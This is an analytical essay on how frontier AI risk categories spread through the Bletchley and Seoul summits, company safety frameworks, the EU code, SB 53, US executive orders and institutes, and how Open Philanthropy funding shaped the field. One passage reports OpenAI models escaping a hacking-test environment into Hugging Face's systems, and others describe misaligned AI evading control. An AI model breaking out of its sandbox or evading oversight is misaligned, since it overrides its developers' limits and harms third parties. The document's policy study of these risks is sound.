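Two days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they affirmed that fairness, privacy and bias mitigation needed attention. In a separate paragraph on the most capable models, they warned of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned disinformation as a risk that such models might amplify. Their agenda for future work covered only these frontier risks. The UK government's press summary of the agreement listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns.

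The separation made it easier to agree. China, the United States and Saudi Arabia would have struggled to agree on what counts as a biased answer, but none of them wants terrorists to have a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) similarly describes the risks in company policies as "generally acknowledged across jurisdictions" and notes that international law already covers some of them, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. The need for agreement adds to the six explanations for the list. If many parties with different politics have to sign a document, they will favour dangers that nobody defends, whether or not those are the largest.

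At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024). According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies had to release the details before a summit in France in early 2025.

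The commitments did not specify which risks needed thresholds. Governments were slightly more specific. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that 27 nations would work together on thresholds for severe risks, including help with building biological and chemical weapons. The ministers also recognised models that evade human oversight as a severe risk. A company that had to write its first framework before the French summit could find more detail in the already public frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

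### What companies put in their frameworks

Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments. Of the twelve frameworks that METR reviewed in December 2025, eleven include biological weapons, either alone or as part of a wider category. Two include persuasion or manipulation (those of Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA), and two include discrimination (those of NVIDIA and Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses).

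Cohere's list is unusual because it covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, but doesn't mention biological weapons. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than only catastrophes. A company whose customers might use its model to screen job applicants has a practical reason to worry about discrimination law. This suggests that much of the agreement among the other companies comes from an earlier decision to write policies about catastrophes, which are unlikely to include bias.

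#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, concerned large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, "directly caused by an AI model". It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model reached the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it showed low-level autonomous ability.

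A year later Anthropic withdrew its threshold for autonomous replication. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the original threshold as an attempt "to establish some threshold" while the company came to understand the threats better. Anthropic had since concluded that these abilities didn't require stronger safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead to more tests. It also added a threshold for AI that significantly speeds up AI development.

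OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar changes. Both began with a category for autonomy, and both later set a threshold for automated AI research but not for replication. All three companies demoted a danger they had started with, so they were not keeping the list purely out of habit. The change was limited, though, because they replaced that danger with a different route to loss of control.

When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, the version of 8 July was still current. It has four thresholds:

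- significant help for people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse
- misaligned AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage
- AI that automates research, or dramatically accelerates it, in fields such as weapons development and AI itself

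Anthropic, one of the leading companies, no longer has thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons. It has none for cyberattacks either, although that scenario seems the most firmly established in 2026 and METR listed cyber operations among the dangers in the 2025 version. The company describes the policy as covering the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and still deals with other harms through its usage rules and its research on societal impacts.

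#### OpenAI

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It tracked cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. At the highest level of persuasion, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The second version, in April 2025, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and autonomous replication became research categories, which the company studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether because it judged that persuasion did not meet its criteria for tracking. It planned to handle persuasion instead by investigating misuse and through its usage rules, including restrictions on political campaigning.

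In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs, which is some evidence that companies will act on listed dangers even when doing so is expensive. It was less clear who would apply the new rules. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained.

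On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first of its models to meet the highest cybersecurity threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of strongly defended targets, all without human direction. OpenAI said that a model at this level required stronger safeguards.

#### Google DeepMind

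Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, set thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Version 3.0, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation, to cover models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. METR's review of that version also lists CBRN, cyberattacks, machine-learning research and misalignment. OpenAI had much the same evidence but had stopped tracking persuasion five months before version 3.0 came out.

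### How the list became law

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its preamble explains which risks general-purpose models might pose, and credits "international approaches" with identifying some of them. It doesn't name these sources, but "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" comes from the Bletchley Declaration, and "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" comes from the White House commitments, which American companies had accepted voluntarily in 2023. European legislators also copied the White House list of weapons, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication and bias in the same order, then added disinformation and privacy.

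A preamble helps people interpret a law but imposes no duties. For the details, the EU asked independent experts to draft a code of practice. Bengio, who had co-written the May 2023 paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. The first draft, in November 2024, named six systemic risks, the Act's term for risks with large effects on the EU market. Two of them, large-scale discrimination and automated AI research, did not survive as separate items. The final code, published in July 2025, names four:

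- **CBRN**, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors"
- **loss of control**, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- **cyber offence**, meaning help with "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks"
- **harmful manipulation**, meaning the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or powerful decision-makers

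Companies that sign the code must assess these four risks. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society, so a company can add discrimination back if it finds that its model poses a systemic risk of it. In practice, the four compulsory risks are likely to get more work than any that a company adds itself. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

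California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk by both the size of the harm and the way it happens. The model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
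- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The three routes closely resemble the examples in Biden's order, and the law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models it covers. Because of the phrase about human oversight, the cyber provision may not cover a gang that uses a model as an assistant in a break-in, although company frameworks would. The definition also requires the harm to come from a single incident, which excludes nearly every structural risk. If a chatbot gave slightly bad medical advice to millions of people and thousands died over several years, those deaths would not qualify.

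New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach. The version legislators passed in June 2025 defined a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from either a CBRN weapon or a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

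The companies subject to these laws also influenced them. Anthropic believes that the principles in its policy and similar ones helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. It has an interest in taking credit, but GovAI also calls company frameworks a foundation for all three. The text of SB 53 supports the claim too, since it requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds and explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Companies can therefore affect their own obligations under the law by agreeing on a practice.

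The laws have also separated companies' legal duties from their voluntary commitments. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves California's definition to a separate compliance document. A reader who checks only the voluntary policy will miss dangers that the company must address by law.

### How Washington narrowed its list

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His own order on advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), introduced the term "covered frontier model" in June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of cyber capabilities. A model that could design a new pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

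Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short to identify the risks. It describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making AI act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks.

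The federal definition went from three scenarios to one in under three years. The change followed rapid progress in AI models' hacking abilities. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Officials may have concentrated on cyberattacks because the evidence there was strongest, which would count against path dependence. But new evidence about hacking is not a reason to drop biology from the definition. A focus on protecting the government's own networks could also explain the choice, since the order begins with the defence of national security systems.

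### Two institutes change their names

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, with the aim of minimising surprise "from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute planned to evaluate models in four areas: help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks; the security of AI systems; loss of control; and societal impacts, including manipulation, privacy, biased outputs and effects on democracy. This remit was wider than the list of frontier risks in the declaration that countries signed at the summit.

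In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to reflect a focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not "focus on bias or freedom of speech", but offered no evidence that models had become less biased. The decision looks political. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced it just before the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on defence and foreign policy.

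The change of name overstated the change in the institute's work. CSIS describes the institute's tests of hacking and of knowledge in biology and chemistry, where models had beaten expert baselines on several tests by 2025. The institute's 2025 review of trends also covered self-replication, political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, and its researchers worked on a persuasion experiment with nearly 77,000 participants. Much of the original programme on societal impacts therefore survived, with bias as the clear exception.

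The American institute changed more. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Department of Commerce. The institute planned guidance on subjects as varied as labelling AI-generated content and reducing algorithmic discrimination. NIST also made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not cover every leading company or require anyone to publish the results.

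In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. The Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI also evaluates foreign models. It compared the capabilities and security of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with those of American models, and checked how often they repeated the Chinese government's political claims. That last test concerns a kind of persuasion, but CAISI included it as part of assessing a foreign rival.

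"Demonstrable" should in principle exclude dangers that exist only in forecasts, which would make loss of control hard to include. It is less clear why the word covers biological weapons, for which the evidence was disputed in mid-2025, but not discrimination, which researchers had demonstrated many times. The interests of security agencies explain the selection better than the word does. Under the 2026 order, however, even a CAISI focused on security has a small role in the most sensitive work. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and NIST is only one of the bodies that other departments must consult.

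### Following bias and persuasion through the documents

The table lists the dangers each document singles out for testing, thresholds or regulation. It includes only the frontier risks from the Bletchley Declaration and only the dangers in Executive Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

| Document | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Persuasion or disinformation | Bias |
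|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biological, chemical, radiological | Yes | Self-replication | No | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Evading human control | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Biotechnology | Yes | Yes | Disinformation | No |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Model autonomy | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Biological | Yes | Autonomy, AI research | No | No |
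| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological, chemical | Yes | AI self-improvement | No | No |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | CBRN | As an autonomous crime | As an autonomous crime | No | No |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not compulsory |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Misalignment, AI research | Yes | No |
| SB 53, September 2025 | CBRN | If autonomous | Evading control | No | No |
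| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical, biological | No | Misalignment, automated research | No | No |

Bias appears as a full item only in the oldest document. It was removed from the American reporting rule in 2023, from the compulsory part of the European code during drafting, and from the British institute's remit in 2025. The people responsible had different reasons. The American rule depended on a defence law, the British government wanted a security institute, and companies had decided to write about catastrophes.

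A reasonable argument for leaving bias off the list is that it is better handled elsewhere. Discrimination law already applies to employers and lenders who use AI, and the AI Act has separate rules for systems that screen job applicants or assess credit. Specialists in those fields may address bias better than a team that tests whether models can help someone make nerve agents.

The argument depends on the other place remaining available, and in the United States that became less certain. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order objecting to state AI laws, published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It cited Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which it claimed might force models to produce false results. Two years earlier the White House had asked companies to test for discrimination, and now it was attacking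 a state for prohibiting it. A change of government explains that reversal, rather than any change in the evidence about bias.

Persuasion has had a less consistent history. It was prominent in the 2018 report on malicious uses and was OpenAI's main worry about GPT-2, yet the White House left it out of the five subjects. The companies did promise to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, so labeling may have seemed enough to deal with disinformation. OpenAI included persuasion in its first framework and dropped it in April 2025. The EU made it a compulsory subject in July, and Google DeepMind added it in September.

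The new European rule may have influenced Google DeepMind, since Google had agreed to sign the code that summer. The company also had its own research on manipulation, and it is unclear from the dates which mattered more. OpenAI signed the code too, so it has to assess manipulation for European regulators even though its own framework no longer tracks it. The two companies sell similar products but made opposite decisions within months of each other. The difference probably came from each company's rules for what belongs in a framework, because if severity alone had decided what went on the list, at least one of them must have misjudged manipulation badly.

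### How much agreement there is behind the agreement

The documents influenced one another in several ways. Sometimes drafters copied words, as in the AI Act's preamble. The phrase about lowering barriers to entry appears with only small changes in the White House commitments, Biden's order and the European code. Sometimes a rule required companies to produce a document without specifying its contents, as at Seoul, and newcomers could work from the frameworks of established companies. California's law directs companies to their industry's consensus.

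The industry has also used its own practices to define that consensus. The Frontier Model Forum identified three domains on which agreement was emerging: CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. As support, it noted that every member's framework included at least two of them. All six members were subject to the Seoul commitments or an equivalent promise, and three had written the frameworks that the others could consult. The Forum also gave reasons for choosing these domains, including that the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, but its members' agreement adds little to those reasons.

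Researchers then use the consensus as a starting point. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* examines six dangers. It includes CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because, citing the Forum, it says frontier companies base their tests on them. It adds gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Using the companies' tests to choose examples is sensible, but a later reader could easily count the paper as one more independent endorsement of the three dangers the companies chose.

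Methods spread along with the categories. The Forum recommends threat modelling, a technique from cybersecurity and national security for working out how an attacker would proceed. The paper on catastrophic risks objects that the term implies an attacker, when some AI risks don't have one, and the European code uses "risk modelling" instead. A team that starts by asking who the attacker is will quickly identify weapons and hacking as threats, but may never consider harms that millions of ordinary users cause together without meaning to.

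## Grants, fellowships and citations: did funding set the agenda?

Several people who helped to draw up the list of dangers had worked for the Centre for the Governance of AI or ARC, both of which had received money from Open Philanthropy. Allan Dafoe, the last author of the May 2023 paper on dangerous-capability tests, founded the centre before he joined DeepMind. Jade Leung, who co-organised the workshop behind that paper, had helped run the centre and later became chief technology officer of the British institute. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, founded ARC, which tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the American institute.

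Open Philanthropy is a grant-making organisation with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. When it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it wrote that it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security", beginning in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its critics would agree that the money mattered. The dispute is over whether the money changed which dangers people worried about, or only let more people work on dangers that were serious anyway.

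### Where the money went

Coefficient Giving increased its grants for technical AI safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its biosecurity programme began five years before COVID-19 and has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. The next largest donor in AI safety, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million to the field in 2025.

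The table shows the grants that come up most often in arguments about influence.

| Recipient | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University | $55m (January 2019), $8m (January 2021), $38.92m (August 2021) | $101.9m |
| RAND, a research organisation | $5.5m (April 2023), $10.5m (October 2023), $2.5m (2024), $6m (after July 2024), $2.5m (May 2025) | $27m |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | $1.42m (over three years), $4m (November 2024), $3.43m (February 2025) | $8.85m |
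| The first class of policy fellows | $2.87m (January 2022) | $2.87m |

The $55 million grant created the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy explained that it feared accidents and effects that no single system causes, such as arms races between states. It thought that officials who cared only about technological superiority could make both worse. These fears have little to do with terrorists or hackers, and are closer to structural risk than to anything on the later list. The funder also worried that the new centre might draw attention to AI too early and bring on harmful regulation.

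CSET's staff came largely from the security world. Open Philanthropy named eight members of the founding team, five of whom had worked in American intelligence, defence, homeland security or diplomacy. The director, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence agencies' research organisation. Because the funder deliberately hired people the agencies already trusted, it is hard to separate the funding explanation from the one about security agencies.

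Open Philanthropy gave another $8 million two years later, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists the third grant in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million and called Open Philanthropy its main funder. It also had other funders. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $2 million in November 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity, so a foundation outside effective altruism was also funding work on one of the three scenarios.

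Matheny left CSET for the White House in 2021 and became head of RAND in 2022. The gifts to RAND came after his move, and each was for him to spend at his discretion, an unusual degree of trust in one person. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* explains that he used the first for a policy training programme and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a centre for China studies and RAND's graduate school as further uses. Open Philanthropy gave more in 2024, then $6 million that went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists the gift of May 2025. RAND's yearly revenue is several hundred million dollars, most of it from the US government, so RAND did not depend on this donor as CSET did.

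Much of the biosecurity money has nothing to do with AI and pays for better masks, ultraviolet light that disinfects rooms, and ways of detecting new diseases. SecureBio studies whether language models could help someone make a virus, but its grants cover far more than that. Open Philanthropy gave it $1.42 million for research on the risks of advanced biotechnology. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* describes a $4 million grant as general support, and Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* describes a $3.43 million grant for a system that looks for pathogens by sequencing genetic material. Counting all of this as money for the chatbot-and-bioweapon scenario would overstate that scenario's funding.

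The timing is also evidence against the simple claim that funding set the agenda. Open Philanthropy funded both AI safety and biosecurity from about 2015, but the 2018 report on malicious uses did not include the scenario that combines the two. That scenario became prominent only in 2023, by which time a chatbot could answer laboratory questions.

The funder's influence is easiest to see in training. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. MATS began with five fellows and now takes cohorts of around 100. Berger writes that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security, and that they make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. This is what we would expect if funding set the agenda, but applicants to an AI safety programme are mostly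 worried about AI already, so the figure is better evidence that they found jobs than that the money changed their minds.

### Fellows in Congress

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy put $2,869,940 into placing fifteen fellows in Washington, about $190,000 each including running costs. Ten went to think tanks, and five went to the Department of Defense, the Department of Health and Human Services, the federal cybersecurity agency, a Senate subcommittee and the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. Later classes came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to Granted AI, a database built from tax filings.

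All fifteen fellows in the first class had posts in AI (ten) or biosecurity (five), but the programme evidently did not screen out people who cared about discrimination. According to the biographies Open Philanthropy published, Michael Yang had researched algorithmic fairness and went to work on equity in public technology, and Krystal Jackson had worked on a Census Bureau project about bias and AI.

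Politico brought the fellowships to national attention in October 2023. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised its finding that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Then-Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation (Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young) each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to cover such salaries.

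Lazzaro called the influence covert, which is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy had published the names and host offices of the first class on its website, though few voters would have looked there. Lazzaro also points out that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of that year's fellowship. But fellows have an advantage over lobbyists because they work in the senator's office and advise the senator as staff.

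The reporting showed which offices the fellows worked in, but their influence has to be inferred, and the best check available is what their senators did next. In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a roadmap for AI policy. It called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research, and it covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright as well as national security and long-term risks. If the fellows were trying to focus these senators mainly on catastrophe, they had little success.

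### Drafts for the White House

The evidence about RAND is stronger. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for Biden's executive order, especially for the section requiring developers to report their safety tests. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised this in a letter to Matheny (2024). He noted that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, although a RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six policy recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023.

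The letter is partisan, and much of it is about social media censorship. Cruz wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of the AI companies. He also described Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Matheny had left the previous December. Still, RAND itself admitted to some of its role in the drafting, so the evidence for that role does not depend on Cruz's interpretation.

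It is much less clear that RAND chose the dangers, because the companies' July promises already covered the subjects in the reporting rule. RAND may have helped turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, and may have suggested details that the promises lacked, such as the lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences. Only the drafts could show who proposed what.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used freedom of information records that came out in April 2026 to show that Matheny, while at the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, which they did not for the congressional fellows. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics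 rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

These documents confirm a personal connection between CSET and the White House, but the policy most associated with Buchanan's time there was the restriction on selling advanced chips to China. That policy has little to do with novices making pathogens. It also fits poorly with Open Philanthropy's 2019 fear of officials who pursue technological superiority above all. If Open Philanthropy had been able to dictate what its largest AI policy grantee worked on, the policy would probably have matched its concerns more closely.

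The Washington Examiner sensibly cautions that donors often choose people who already agree with them, but that choice is still a form of influence. A funder that supports a hundred people who independently worry about engineered pandemics, and nobody who worries about entry-level jobs, will change what officials hear without giving any instructions.

Other donors have used similar arrangements. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) described how Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation had indirectly paid staff in Biden's science office. Schmidt is a former head of Google with heavy investments in AI companies, and his network is better known for urging the United States to stay ahead of China than for warning about rogue AI. Officials were therefore hearing from at least two rich donors with different priorities.

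### Following the footnotes

Funding can also shape an agenda by supporting research that later authors cite. *Propaganda or Science*, the 2023 essay by a pseudonymous critic, tested this by tracing footnotes in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). That paper, by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release for anyone to download. The critic read every source it cited for the claim that such models could help bioterrorists.

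The sources were background material, statements by Anthropic and OpenAI, and research papers. The critic judged them by the essay's two conditions. The substitution principle requires uplift, so evidence that a chatbot can explain virology doesn't count if a library can do the same. The blocker principle requires that the missing information be what stops attackers. If they fail because they can't grow the organism, even an excellent explanation of its genome won't help them.

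The critic found almost nothing that met these standards. The background material showed only the undisputed point that biological weapons are dangerous. Anthropic's statements were the best evidence, but they rested on unpublished data. The research papers led back to the uncontrolled classroom exercise at MIT, which came from the laboratory of Kevin Esvelt, who also co-founded SecureBio. Open Philanthropy had given the group $264,000. A newer SecureBio paper had no control group either. The critic concluded that footnotes gave an illusion of evidence, that Open Philanthropy had paid for nearly all the weak papers, and that it should stop funding research that would reach the same result whatever the truth was.

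Some people who work in the field conceded a good deal in their replies. An author of the SecureBio paper accepted that some of the criticism was justified, and a co-author of the Seger paper thought the points about the cited literature were valid. Several readers agreed that the models of 2023 gave bioterrorists little help, but objected that the Seger paper had never claimed otherwise. The paper said in a footnote that it was not claiming existing models were already too risky, and that it made no prediction about the next generation.

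The critic answered that the paper described a danger from models in an indefinite future but recommended policies for the present. This seems right, though it doesn't make the policies wrong, since it is reasonable to prepare for a danger before it arrives. To justify such preparation, the paper needed a forecast with reasons behind it. Experiments on the weaker models of 2023 were a poor substitute, whatever their results.

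A SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy paid for the work, argued that it is unfair to judge biosecurity researchers only by their published papers, because their views rest partly on things they can't publish, such as realistic ways for an amateur to recreate the 1918 influenza virus. The employee admitted that this is a difficult situation, since someone who misunderstands a secret example is still mistaken. The critic replied that an organisation which wants laws passed on secret evidence has to be above reproach in everything else, and suggested paying trusted opponents to check the work. Governments already do something similar by showing classified evidence to outsiders with security clearance, which would have been a better answer than asking readers to trust the footnotes.

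An employee of another grantee addressed the charge that the funder got the results it wanted, writing that in a year and a half Open Philanthropy had never, to the employee's knowledge, asked for work on a particular topic, with one exception. Berger's letter also warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". But funders do sometimes name topics, and an organisation that hopes for another grant can choose its work accordingly. In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals on engineered biological threats, citing the possibility that AI could lower barriers for people who want novel weapons. Founders Pledge, which advises other donors, wrote that it would be "especially excited" to see SecureBio do more policy advocacy, and wanted to help expand its team on the misuse of language models.

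The funder has also paid for work by sceptics. The critic had cited a paper for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle to a biological weapon, and its author worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the funder supported. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton $863,143 for a project led by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. In January 2024 RAND published the results of an exercise in which the language models of the time gave no statistically significant help in planning a biological attack. So the funder's money did not always produce the same result, but most of it went to studying the same question, whether AI helps bioterrorists. Grants to sceptics who study that question still direct research towards it.

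The essay treats one policy paper as typical of the field, partly because people in AI policy had praised it. But a reader pointed out that all four people cited for this praise had co-authored the paper. A fairer test would compare the methods and findings of a sample of papers funded by the donor with those of a sample that were not.

### How a community keeps its questions alive

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, looks at more than one paper. The study is qualitative. Its authors treat AI safety as a community with its own ways of producing and judging knowledge, and they examine four places where this happens:

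- online forums and career advice, which bring people in and steer them towards jobs in the field
- forecasting, which turns opinions about future AI into probabilities and dates that other people can cite
- AI safety research, much of which members of the community publish and discuss among themselves
- prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions that the community already considers important

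Each activity supports the others. A student might read a forecast on a forum, win a prize for an essay about it, get a grant to study the problem and then take a job at a company or government institute. Ahmed and colleagues argue that community members' views will keep reaching public debate because those members have spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. The careers of Dafoe, Leung and Christiano fit this description well.

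The study explains how a concern can persist without outside scrutiny, which makes path dependence more plausible, but it is weaker evidence that the concern is mistaken. Algorithmic bias researchers and climate scientists also have their own conferences, fellowships and sympathetic foundations. Without a comparison with such fields, it is hard to say whether AI safety is unusually closed or just young. The study also deals mainly with ideas about human extinction, so it can better explain why loss of control is on the list than why cyberattacks are, since cybersecurity is a large profession of its own.

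### What companies gain

Some critics think the companies benefit more than the donor. Critics quoted by Politico feared that talk of long-term risks would distract Congress from immediate rules restricting technology firms. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open models. Cruz made a related argument from the right, writing that Biden's order would "protect powerful and established AI companies".

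These two theories predict different behaviour. If the companies wanted a distraction, they would talk about catastrophe but resist any binding law. If they wanted to burden smaller rivals, they would welcome strict laws about catastrophe.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, provided a test. It covered weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on infrastructure, dangers that companies had put on their own lists. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The following year, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a network of political groups whose operatives campaigned against AI laws. For most large companies, then, the record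 fits distraction better than a wish for strict rules. It also fits a third possibility, that many people at these companies believe the danger is real and still don't want to be regulated.

The theory that fear of bioterrorism was part of a plan to eliminate free competitors looks weaker now, and if there was such a plan, it failed. One reader of *Propaganda or Science* thought it quite possible that within two years the government would ban open models more capable than GPT-4 because of the biological risk. In July 2024 the Commerce Department, which Biden's order had told to study the question, recommended against restricting open models for the time being. In August 2025 OpenAI, supposedly one of the planners, released open models of its own.

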